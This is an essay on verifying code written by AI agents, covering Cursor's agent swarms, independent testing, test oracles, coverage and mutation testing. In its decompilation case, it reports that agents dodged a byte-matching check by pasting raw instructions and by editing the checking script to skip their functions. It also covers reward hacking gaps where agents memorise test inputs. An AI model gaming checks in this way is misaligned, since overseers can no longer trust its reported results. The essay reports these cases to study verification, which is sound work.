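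The next design had separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could hand a whole area to a sub-planner. Workers completed one task each without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor tested the system by having its agents work on a web browser called FastRender for about a week. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak, and that most of their changes did not conflict because the planners had given them tasks with little overlap.

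At first the system also had an integrator, an agent that checked quality and combined the workers' changes. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account from February, Lin says the integrator quickly became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to go through it. Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts. Cursor also removed the judge because the agents were reasonably good at finishing the work they were instructed to do.

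Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typing mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin reports that errors stayed at a small, steady rate without the rule. He suggests having an agent regularly clean up a separate copy for release.

The integrator was the only agent responsible for checking quality across the whole system. Dropping it made sense for speed, but the final design had only planners and workers, and neither was assigned that job.

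### The browser that came out

Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported finding no version among the browser's last 100 that compiled cleanly. Recent changes had entered the code while its automatic checks were failing.

Cursor soon fixed the build. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, then ran the browser and found that Google's home page and his own site were legible, despite faults such as a huge plus sign floating near a button. So the agents had built a browser that roughly worked. The clean copy that Lin recommends would probably have prevented much of the criticism of Cursor.

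The structure was harder to fix. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the architecture 2.1 out of 5 and maintainability 1.3, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The parts depended on one another so heavily that isolating one for testing would be hard. Software Improvement Group sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to find problems, but Cursor's own account also reports a problem with the architecture. Lin says an early version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and blames the initial instructions.

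One agent needed a JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs inside web pages, while other agents were still writing one. Willison reports that the agent installed an existing engine and planned to replace it later. The existing engine was a sensible stand-in during development, but it was now part of the product. A team needs a list of its stand-ins and a test that fails if any of them remains in the release.

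In a later run, the agents reorganised the browser into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but within a few days they had it nearly working again. They also got several times as much done as before and spent much less time waiting for code to compile.

### What the later swarm changed

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared Cursor's old system with a new one. Both had to write a version of the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the original code, its tests and internet access from the new system. It scored both systems on held-out tests, which the builder never sees, consisting of millions of database queries with known answers.

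After four hours the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one ranged from 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%. With the model Grok 4.5 in all roles, the old system went so badly that Cursor paused it before the end of its second hour:

| Grok 4.5 building SQLite | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
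| Conflicts between agents' changes | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst single file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system's 54 packages included three for SQL, the database query language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work. In the new system, a planner must make design decisions itself and ensure that no two branches it delegates involve deciding the same question. Agents also record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to it.

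The payment service had "find" and "add", but no part was responsible for preventing a double charge. In the old SQLite run, several parts were responsible for the same thing and could each do it differently. Someone testing a single part can't see either mistake.

Cursor also brought back quality control, but without a single checkpoint. A neutral agent resolves conflicts between changes, and several reviewers examine the work, each with different information. Lin suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot, but Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the better division.

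A better division may also leave less code to test. With one pair of models, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The same may be true of browsers. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, a critic of FastRender, built a simple browser in three days with a single agent and 20,000 lines of code. FastRender took more than a million lines, though it attempted more.

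The perfect SQLite score shows only that the database gives the right answers to the test suite's queries. A database that loses data when the power fails halfway through a write could still pass.

### Do hard problems divide at all?

Engineers long ago identified the parts of familiar products like compilers and databases. Alignment proposals that use trees of agents make a stronger assumption, that people or AI systems can divide almost any difficult problem. The critic who compared AI overseers with Godzilla has also attacked this idea, in what he calls an uncharitable rant.

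The critic argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract together, only the owner knows what the business needs and only the lawyer knows the law. He expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the pair. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he sees no good general solution. A method for aligning AI that needs most problems to divide well will fail if it keeps running into problems that don't.

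He also expects errors in a deep tree to be worse than random errors. People at each level choose which answers to pass up, so convincing wrong answers get passed up further than unconvincing ones, even if everyone is honest.

A commenter with engineering experience described how the best solution to a problem can lie outside the part of the system where the problem appears. Sometimes the solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes the solution to a chip problem was to notice that the customer needed something else. Ten people could design such a product only by constantly explaining things to one another, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

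Other commenters thought copies of an AI would do better than employees. One pointed out that the copies could work out a sophisticated way of cooperating once and then all use it, whereas a company has to train each new person. The critic accepted this, but said somebody should test it if the proposals depend on it. Another commenter argued that economic theory traces most of the inefficiency in organisations to people wanting different things, a problem that copies with a shared goal would not have. The critic answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

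In late 2018 the research organisation Ought asked volunteers to work in relay on Project Euler problems, mathematical puzzles that need a short program and would take one volunteer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the code and a page of notes to somebody new. The players started 40 problems and solved four. One of the unsolved problems passed through 41 players, and its code still contained a single wrong line when the last player worked on it.

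This evidence is weaker than it looks. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the harder problems would hardly have had enough time even if handovers had been instant. The result also does little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expected the failure. One commenter who defended the proposals had predicted it because ten minutes is too short to explain a hard problem to someone else.

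One player recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could do without knowing the full problem. Project Euler checks only whether the final number is right, so players who inherited the wrong line had no help finding it. Testing each function separately might have led them to it.

Carlini's compiler was also a relay, with nearly 2,000 sessions that each began with no memory of the last. Unlike the volunteers, each session had a large set of tests that showed what was broken and whether a repair had worked. But the kernel gave the agents only one result for the whole job, so Carlini had to find a new way of testing, and the compiler's design came from decades of earlier work. The project is good evidence that agents can divide a familiar kind of system, but much weaker evidence about a task like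 Christiano's textbook on general relativity, where the writers would have to discover what the parts are.

Cursor's newer system lets agents correct boundaries that turn out to be in the wrong place. An agent that thinks central code must change may change it, even outside its own area, and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that depended on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error reads the comment and updates its own part.

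This works only when the compiler can detect the disagreement. If somebody changed the payment service's storage part to keep records for 12 hours instead of 24, every part would still compile, but customers who retried after 13 hours would pay twice.

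## Choosing the testers and deciding what they may see

Whoever sets up a build-and-test cycle has to choose a tester for each part and decide what the tester may read, whether the tester may change the code, and how much the builder learns about the tests. Organisations that build spacecraft and weapons worked out rules on this for human teams long ago, and many of those rules also apply to AI agents.

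### Three kinds of independence

According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, adding people to a development team lets it understand a system too large for any one person to understand, but the team still can't be fully objective about its own work. On the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, problems were discovered well into operations, although some of the agency's best engineers had worked on the software.

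The 2004 edition of Standard 1012, from the engineering association IEEE (2005), defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the testers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools or check any they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the testing budget, so that developers can't divert it if development falls behind. NASA's standard defines the three kinds in much the same way. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of Standard 1012.

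Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt all three to AI agents:

| Kind | For an AI tester | What could go wrong in the payment service without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The tester has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model | The tester reads the builder's note that claims arrive one at a time, and never sends two together |
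| Managerial | The program that runs the builder does not start, configure or stop the tester | The builder asks a helper to "check that claim works" and stops it after the first pass |
| Financial, renamed "incentive" | The tester's reward does not depend on the builder's success | A tester rewarded whenever all tests pass learns to write easy tests |

The original funding problem also remains. Testing uses computation, and if the builder and tester share one allowance, a builder that needs many attempts may leave little for the tester. A separate allowance for the tester prevents this.

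IEEE describes five common testing arrangements, which differ in how independent the testers are from the developers. In the most independent, a separate company tests software whose failure could kill people. At the other end, testers work alongside the developers and mainly check that the developers follow procedures. In between, a company tests its own product with staff who didn't build it. IEEE warns that these staff may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. A reviewer launched by the coding agent whose work it checks is at best as independent as these staff.

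Many companies use coding agents in roughly this way. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code. The figure also doesn't distinguish reviews in the builder's own session from reviews in a new one. Few of these organisations seem to rely on agents alone, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects.

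The easiest step towards technical independence is to run the review in a fresh context, meaning a model session that has seen none of the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. Song (2026) tested how much this helps in *Cross-Context Review* by planting five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then having Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session found 27% of the errors, and a review in the original session found 28%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, so it scored slightly higher on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms (28.6% against 27.1%), but this difference could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh one. Song first reported that a fresh session also beat a single review in the original session, but withdrew that claim after finding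 that the records of one run could not be verified.

The experiment may understate the benefit. Song planted the errors in finished work, so the original conversation presumably contained no arguments for them. When a builder reasons its way to a mistake, that reasoning stays in the conversation and can mislead any reviewer who works there.

### Should the tester read the code?

A tester who reads the code can see where it is likely to break. The payment service's first storage code, for example, searched and added in separate steps, so a careful reader would soon think of sending two claims at once. A tester without the code would have to get that idea from the specification.

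A tester who reads the code risks taking the expected results from it too. Suppose the payment logic must refuse keys more than 24 hours old, but the builder's code also refuses a key that is exactly 24 hours old. A tester working from the specification tries a key of exactly 24 hours and expects the payment to go through. A tester working from the code may try the same key, see that the code refuses it, and write a test that expects the refusal. That test passes on the faulty code and will fail as soon as somebody corrects it.

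Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much harm this does. They had five models write ten solutions each to short Python tasks from three standard collections. From the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, they discarded those that failed more than half of a collection's own tests, then chose the one whose fault was hardest to catch for each task. A set of AI-written tests counted as detecting the fault if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

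In one arrangement, the session contained a request for code, the faulty program as the model's reply, and then a request for tests. In the other, a new session received only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better in the second arrangement, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

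The new session lacked both the builder's conversation and the code, so the absence of either could explain the difference. To separate the two, Konstantinou and colleagues also gave a new session the description and the faulty code. Its fault detection rate was on average 13 points lower than that of a session with only the description, about the same drop as in the full conversation. A session with only the code did 2 points worse than one with both the code and the description. So a fresh context helps little if the tester starts by reading the builder's faulty code.

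Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the loss to the way language models write. A model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything already in the session. Faulty code therefore influences the tests written after it, including their expected answers, which the researchers call error propagation. The code passes the tests because both contain the same mistake.

Their other measurements fit this explanation. The tests written from the description were not more numerous and did not run noticeably more of the code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a method that showed the model the code and had it check its own tests produced 7,789 tests, against 4,374 from the description alone, but found fewer faults. Models asked to reason step by step or to summarise the code first also found fewer faults than they did from the description alone. Tests written with the code in view often used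 an input on which the faulty program misbehaved, but expected the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected answers directly, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

The figures of 14% and 25% probably won't carry over to large systems. Most tasks were short exercises whose descriptions contain nearly everything a tester needs, although testers still did better with the description than with the code when Konstantinou and colleagues made some descriptions vaguer. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-mini, and stronger models may be better at distinguishing what the specification requires from what the code does. Every program was faulty, so the results don't cover a tester who reads correct code.

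In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how seeing correct or faulty code affected the tests written by 11 older models, including GPT-4. On three collections of short tasks, tests written from the task description alone caught an average of 41% of the faulty programs. Adding a correct program to the description raised this to 47%, and adding a faulty one lowered it to 38%. Reading the code therefore helps only when the code is correct, which the tester doesn't yet know. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI-written tests are better suited to protecting mature code from later damage than to checking new code.

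The safest course is for the tester to read the specification before the code. In Sion and April's procedure, the tester writes tests from the specification and the interface alone, then freezes them before reading the code. After reading it, the tester may add tests but not change the frozen ones. The frozen tests can't inherit a mistake from the code, and the later ones can target weak points such as the two-step search.

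Many existing systems have no specification. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent write down what each function requires and guarantees, then write tests from that document. The agent inferred the requirements and guarantees from the code, its comments and how other code uses it. On 90 past bugs in Google's software, it caught 63.2% within five runs, 9.8 percentage points more than an agent that wrote tests straight away. The tests caught the bug 55% of the time when the document covered the behaviour that the bug broke, but only 19% of the time when it didn't. Having a developer correct the document before the agent writes tests is therefore probably worthwhile.

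The agent in this experiment read the repaired code, and Tufano and colleagues then ran its tests on the faulty version. Their result is good evidence that an agent's tests can protect code that already works. But an agent that infers a specification from faulty code may write the fault into the specification.

### Who repairs, and what the builder sees

Sion and April bar testers from repairing the defects they find. A tester who makes repairs becomes a second builder, with the same interest in seeing the tests pass, and the new code then needs its own independent tester. The rule does have a drawback. Handing a repair to somebody else takes time, as the volunteers in Ought's ten-minute relay found, and the tester often already knows how to fix the defect. IEEE has a similar rule for inspections, in which a few colleagues examine a product together. The inspectors look for problems and later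 confirm that the author has resolved them, but they don't suggest corrections.

Sion and April did not compare this rule with an alternative. A team that wants quick repairs could let testers make them and then send each repair to another tester. This would keep most of the protection but require an extra session.

Sion and April also hide the tester's tests from the builder. The builder receives only counterexamples, never the test code or a suggested fix. A builder that can see all the tests and stops work when they pass has no reason to handle inputs the tests don't cover.

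*SpecBench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks for AI agents, measures the size of this problem. The agent works with visible tests of individual features, while the evaluators hold out tests that combine features. The reward hacking gap is the share of visible tests that pass minus the share of held-out tests that pass. Sion and April cite its findings that leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests but still fail held-out ones, and that the gap grows with the size of the program. Some programs contained memorised test inputs, but others were just incomplete. The gap therefore includes both cheating and honest failures to make features work together, like the payment service's double charge after 25 hours.

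Showing the builder some tests can be useful. Carlini's agents made progress on their compiler because they could run its tests after each change and see what they had broken. A builder that receives only counterexamples learns of its failures a few at a time and may need many more rounds.

Sion and April therefore give the builder a small visible set and keep the rest hidden. Each counterexample the tester reports still reveals part of the hidden set. When the builder returns a repair, the tester should try similar inputs as well as the reported one, in case the builder has fixed only that case.

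### Four gaps and a verification contract

Even a fully independent tester can't find everything that goes wrong between what people want and what happens in use. Sion and April divide that distance into four gaps, and the payment service has an example of each:

| Gap | Lies between | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | A customer clicks "pay" twice, the web page makes two keys, and the service charges twice as specified | A person approves what the system must demonstrate |
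| Conformance | The specification and the program | Two simultaneous claims both return "new" | Testers compare the program with the specification |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The builder passes every visible test, but none of them sends simultaneous claims | Testers keep their own tests hidden |
| Model | Assumed conditions and real ones | A shop's clock runs an hour fast | The team learns from live use |

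For the requirement gap, Sion and April propose a document called a Verification Contract, which states what someone must demonstrate before release. For each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims a test could prove false, and the evidence each one needs. It also lists questions the specification leaves open. An AI agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before any code exists, so that the builder can't fit the claims to the program afterwards.

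An entry for the payment service might look like this:

- Requirement: however often a request arrives with the same key, the service charges the card at most once.
- Guarantee: if several requests with one key arrive together, only one reaches the card network.
- Guarantee: the service refuses a key more than 24 hours old.
- Evidence: tests that interleave the steps of two requests in every possible order, and random sequences of payments, retries and clock changes.
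- Open question: does a key belong to a user's account or to a single login session?

A contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so a person can still review it when the code is far too long to read. It is unknown whether contracts work in practice. In their own experiment, Sion and April gave the testers the specification directly and wrote no contracts.

### An experiment with three services

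Sion and April tested other parts of their procedure on three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the one that stores documents and takes payments. Two AI models with no other role in the main comparison wrote the others, which handle room bookings and equipment loans. Each service came with a correct reference program, a small visible set of tests and a hidden set. The three services had 46 seeded faults (defects planted on purpose) in total, each a small change to the reference program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

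Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, making 15 programs. Each time, it received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. Four kinds of tester then worked in fresh contexts. The first read only the specification, the second read the specification and the code together, and the third wrote tests from the specification before reading the code and adding more. These three used the same model as the builder. The fourth worked like the third but used GPT-5.5, from another provider. Testers who read the code also received up to six mutants (copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each) that their tests had missed.

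| Who wrote the tests | Planted defects caught | False oracles, as a share of tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh tester, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 |
| Fresh tester, specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Fresh tester, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 |
| The same two steps, other provider | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 |

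Sion and April had preregistered their prediction that the two-step tester would beat the builder's own tests. Of the 46 defects, it caught 11 more often than the builder's tests did, 1 less often, and 34 equally often. The gain varied by service. Detection rose from 77% to 93% on documents and payments and from 85% to 100% on room bookings. On equipment loans, both caught the same 14 of 15 defects every time.

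The builder's tests mostly missed subtle interactions. In the payments service, an idempotency key belongs to a user. One planted defect tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again before retrying could pay twice. The builder's program handled this correctly in every run, but the builder's tests never covered it, so they would still pass if a later change broke the rule. For this defect and a similar one, the builder's tests caught 0 of 10 cases and the two-step tester's caught 6.

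It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the fresh context. The two-step tester used about 126,000 extra tokens (the small units of text that models process) per program and learned which mutants it had missed. The builder wrote its tests alongside the program, without that help, and no condition gave it extra time to write more tests in its own session. The specification-only tester is a fairer comparison because it saw no mutants. It still led the builder by 5.5 points, but it too used extra tokens, 67,000 of them, just for testing.

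Sion and April also counted what each step of the two-step procedure caught. Across 46 defects and five runs, or 230 cases, tests from both steps caught the defect in 186, only the tests written from the specification alone caught it in 27, and only the tests written after reading the code caught it in 7. They conclude that specification-first testing accounts for most of what the procedure catches. But the tester could see the earlier tests when it wrote the later ones, so it had less reason to test the same behavior again. The tester that read the specification and code together caught slightly more defects than the one that read only the specification.

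This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that reading the code does harm. The results probably differ because the builder's code was correct here. The older models that Huang and colleagues tested also did better when given correct code. A team that doesn't yet know whether its code is correct has good reason to keep the specification-first step.

That step also helped find gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in their own service, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The specification-only tester raised this question in three of five runs, and the two-step tester raised it in all five. The builder and the tester who read everything at once never did. Any program does something with an empty key, so someone reading the code may not notice that nobody has decided what it should do. However, the GPT-5.5 tester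 also started from the specification and never raised the question.

Points the specification leaves open also lead to false oracles, tests that reject correct behaviour because their expected answer is wrong. Most false oracles in the experiment required behaviour the specification didn't settle, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded. They made up at most 2.3% of any tester's tests, yet a rule that every test must pass before release would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs based on the two-step tester's tests. If each of 100 tests independently has even a 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is wrong. A false oracle blocks a program only when the program fails it, so GPT-5.5 could have the highest share of false oracles and still block nothing.

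Sion and April identified false oracles by running each test on the one reference program for that service. Their documents and payments program happened to accept the unusual passwords, so some tests that required programs to accept them looked valid. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write tests from specifications, applies a stricter check by also running the tests on valid alternative programs, which differ only where the specification leaves a choice. A test that rejects one of these is a false oracle even if the reference program passes it.

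At first the results looked much worse because the program that ran the tests had a bug. It called every test without arguments, so tests designed to run on a list of inputs crashed on every program, correct or not. Of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid, 282 were due to these crashes, and the release rule appeared to block 14 of 15 correct programs with the two-step tester.

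The builder exposed the fault when it received the crashes as counterexamples. It answered that the test functions "were called without their arguments" and left its program unchanged. Sion and April had allowed the builder to reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. Otherwise, it might have damaged working code to satisfy a broken test. IEEE's rule about checking shared tools should therefore cover the program that runs the tests. The main result stands with the fault corrected, since the two-step tester caught 221 of the 230 cases and the builder's tests caught 196.

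The GPT-5.5 tester caught 200. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may just have been less thorough, since it used little more than half as many tokens as the other tester. The result is weak evidence on whether a different model would catch mistakes that the builder and a tester of the same model share, because the builder's final programs contained no known mistakes.

The study's most serious limitation is that all 15 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests in every condition. Sion and April could therefore measure how often the testers would block a good program, but not how often they would stop a faulty release, which is the main reason for having them. Planted defects are a doubtful substitute for real ones, since Dong's auditor missed most of a model's own mistakes while other AI reviewers caught nearly all planted bugs. Measuring how often separate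 testers stop a faulty release will require tasks hard enough that the builder sometimes fails.

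## Writing tests and measuring what they miss

A test needs an input and a way to judge whether the program handled it correctly. AI models can produce thousands of inputs, but judging the results is often harder, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. To test the payment service with a key that is exactly 24 hours old, for example, the tester has to know whether that payment should go through.

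### Where verdicts come from

The simplest oracle is a worked example, an input paired with an answer someone worked out beforehand. For example, a shop sends a $40 payment with a new key, then sends the same request again an hour later. The customer should see one charge of $40, and the second reply should repeat the first. Worked examples are easy to check, but each covers a single case. Testers can also run the program and copy its output into the test as the expected answer, as snapshot testing does. This works if somebody checks the stored output first. Otherwise the test only records what the program did, whether or not it was correct.

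Property-based testing checks properties, which are statements that must hold for every input. For the payment service, one property is that the card network never receives more than one charge for the same key. A program can generate thousands of random sequences of payments, retries and clock changes and check the property after each one, without anyone working out the expected result for each. Many property-based testing libraries also shrink a failing sequence to a short one that still fails. A property may be too weak to catch an obvious defect. A service that never charges anybody satisfies this one, so the tester needs another, such as that a first request with a valid card always produces a charge.

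Sometimes the tester can compare the program with a trusted reference, as Carlini did with GCC. The payment team could write a slow version of the service that handles one request at a time and never deletes a key, then send both versions the same requests and compare the replies and the charges. The comparison would have exposed the double charge after 25 hours.

Companies that replace old software can use the old program as a reference for testing the new one. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) ran three programs in COBOL, a decades-old business language, alongside AI-generated Java translations. An agent searched for inputs that would reach untested parts of the code, and the Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. These matches don't show that the COBOL was correct, because a faithful translation also reproduces the original's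 defects.

Two programs can also check each other when neither is fully trusted. Dan Luu, a former verification engineer, had AI models implement a board game with badly written rules, and another player built a version by a different method. Comparing the two turned up about ten bugs in each. Luu suspects that some bugs remain where both versions make the same mistake, which the comparison can't detect.

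The last kind of oracle is a relation between outputs, which testers use in metamorphic testing. For example, a tester can run a day's requests through the payment service, then run them again from the same starting state with every request sent twice. The total charged should be the same in both runs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct total, which helps when it is hard to work out. But a service that charges $80 for every $40 payment would pass this test, because both totals would be wrong by the same amount.

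None of these oracles makes up for a missing input, such as two claims that arrive at the same moment.

### A game rebuilt before anyone had defined "correct"

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They decompiled about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, so Heumann's team believed the work was good.

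The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used the wrong types and data layouts, invented some logic, and removed logic they considered unnecessary. The original game read its settings directly from memory, but the agents had replaced this with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

Heumann attributes this to the team never having properly defined correctness. The reviewer had the original game to compare with, but the team also wanted bug fixes and support for other operating systems, so any difference from the original might have been intentional. A reference like this can serve as an oracle only after somebody decides which differences from it are allowed. The agents that wrote the code often left comments justifying a difference, and the reviewer accepted these instead of checking the original. The reviewer caught some bugs but didn't question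 design decisions that seemed to fit the goal.

The team eventually postponed its other goals and allowed no differences. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), the new check compiled each reconstructed function with the original tools and compared the result with the original game byte by byte. References to other parts of the program had to point to the same place. A match is very strong evidence that the function behaves like the original, since the same machine code will do the same thing. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a defect, because a compiler can produce different bytes from two versions of a function that behave identically.

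The agents then tried to get around the check by pasting in low-level processor instructions instead of reconstructed C++ and by editing the checking script to skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate automated system and had it verify that nobody had changed the script.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 99% of its functions were present by October and 83% matched the original. The byte check doesn't show which of the others work incorrectly. Still, the 83% figure is far more useful than the first month's 80%, which only measured how many functions the agents had finished.

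### Why coverage says little

Coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches between them, that run during the tests. Many teams use it to judge their tests because it is easy to measure. Suppose the payment logic prevents double charges with four lines:

1. If the key is more than 24 hours old, refuse the request.
2. Claim the key from storage.
3. If the reply is "new", charge the card and return the result.
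4. If the reply is a record, return the result stored in it.

Three tests are enough to run every line of the code. One sends a payment with a new key, another repeats that payment an hour later, and a third uses a key created 25 hours ago. If these tests only check that the service returns a reply, coverage is 100%, but a service that charges twice will still pass.

Low coverage is still informative, because tests cannot check a line they never run. Lingamneni's agent used coverage to find code that the comparison with the COBOL program had not yet reached. High coverage also means more there than usual, because every accepted test compared the output with the reference.

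Tests can improve without any change in coverage. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, points out that a test can reveal a fault without running any new lines. A test with a key exactly 24 hours old would be one example, because the three existing tests already run line 1.

### Mutation testing on the double-charge check

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on each. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

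Give the three tests proper verdicts. The new payment must produce one charge, the repeat an hour later must produce no second charge, and the service must refuse the 25-hour-old key. Here are six possible mutants:

| Mutant | Change to the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Line 1 refuses keys that are 24 hours old or more | Survives |
| B | Line 1 is missing | Caught by the 25-hour test |
| C | Line 3 charges the card whatever the reply | Caught by the repeated payment |
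| D | Line 3 charges only if the reply is not "new" | Caught by the new payment |
| E | Line 4 returns an empty result | Survives |
| F | Line 4 returns the stored result without checking that the reply is a record | Survives |

The tests caught three of the six mutants, but mutant F isn't a fault. Storage returns either "new" or a record, and line 3 handles "new", so the program always has a record when it reaches line 4. Engineers call F an equivalent mutant because no test could distinguish it from the original. Without F, the score is three out of five.

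The surviving mutants show which tests to write. A payment with a key exactly 24 hours old should go through, and a test for this catches mutant A. Mutant E survived because the second test counted charges but didn't check the reply, so the tester adds a check that the repeated request returns the original result. The tests now catch all five mutants.

Equivalent mutants are a problem in large programs because no general method can identify all of them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled this problem in ACH, a system it applied to 10,795 Android classes (units of code). ACH uses a language model to create faults of a particular kind, here ones that could harm privacy, and then writes tests for those that existing tests miss. It produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Of the mutants its detector called equivalent,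 79% were, but the detector found only 47% of all equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. An equivalent mutant that the detector misses wastes computation but never produces a test, because ACH keeps a test only if it catches its mutant. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

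Even a perfect mutation score leaves a lot untested. Mutation only changes code that somebody wrote, so it won't reveal a missing requirement. The five tests above never send two requests at the same time, and no mutant in the table would lead a tester to try it.

A tester can also draw the wrong conclusion about correct behavior from a surviving mutant. If the builder's own code contained the mistake in mutant A, one of its mutants would be the correct program, and a test could catch that mutant only if it expected the wrong refusal. The surviving mutant shows that nobody has tested the 24-hour boundary, but the tester still has to get the expected answer from the specification.

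### Otterson's Tester and Critic

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) automates the steps above with two AI roles. A model called the Tester writes tests for a Python module, and an ordinary program makes mutants and runs the tests on them. The Critic then receives each surviving mutant, including the exact change, and writes tests to catch it. The process stops after four rounds, or sooner if two rounds in a row catch nothing new. A test counts only if it passes twice on the original module and fails on the mutant, so no model decides whether a mutant has been caught.

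That rule treats the original module as correct, so the loop would discard any test that failed because it exposed a real defect in the module. Otterson's loop therefore suits code that already works and needs protection from later changes, as do the tests that Tufano and colleagues' agent wrote from repaired code.

The first experiment used five modules, three of them from Otterson's own projects. In one arrangement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests in a single attempt. In another, it worked in a loop, writing tests and then acting as its own Critic. One module never produced a valid result for the loop because the test runs kept freezing. The other four modules had 303 mutants. The single attempt caught 192 of them, and the loop caught 297, including all 192 caught by the single attempt.

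The size of that gain is uncertain because each arrangement started with newly written tests, and first attempts varied a lot. When Otterson later asked for five sets of tests for one module, the sets caught between 29 and 45 of its 69 mutants. Otterson learned of this problem from a different AI model's review of the manuscript and ran a second experiment to fix it.

This time, Otterson saved each first set of tests, five for each of four modules, and continued from the same saved set in every arrangement. Sonnet 5's Critic rounds caught an average of 78% of the mutants that the saved tests had missed, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The module averages ranged from 99% down to 50%, on a module where the Critic caught five of the ten missed mutants every time. With only four modules, the interval is a rough guide at best.

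Otterson didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the Critic may have caught more than 78% of those that could be caught. But the Critic was scored on the same mutants it had been shown. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can fill gaps in tests once a tool has identified them, and is much weaker evidence of how many unknown defects the finished tests would catch.

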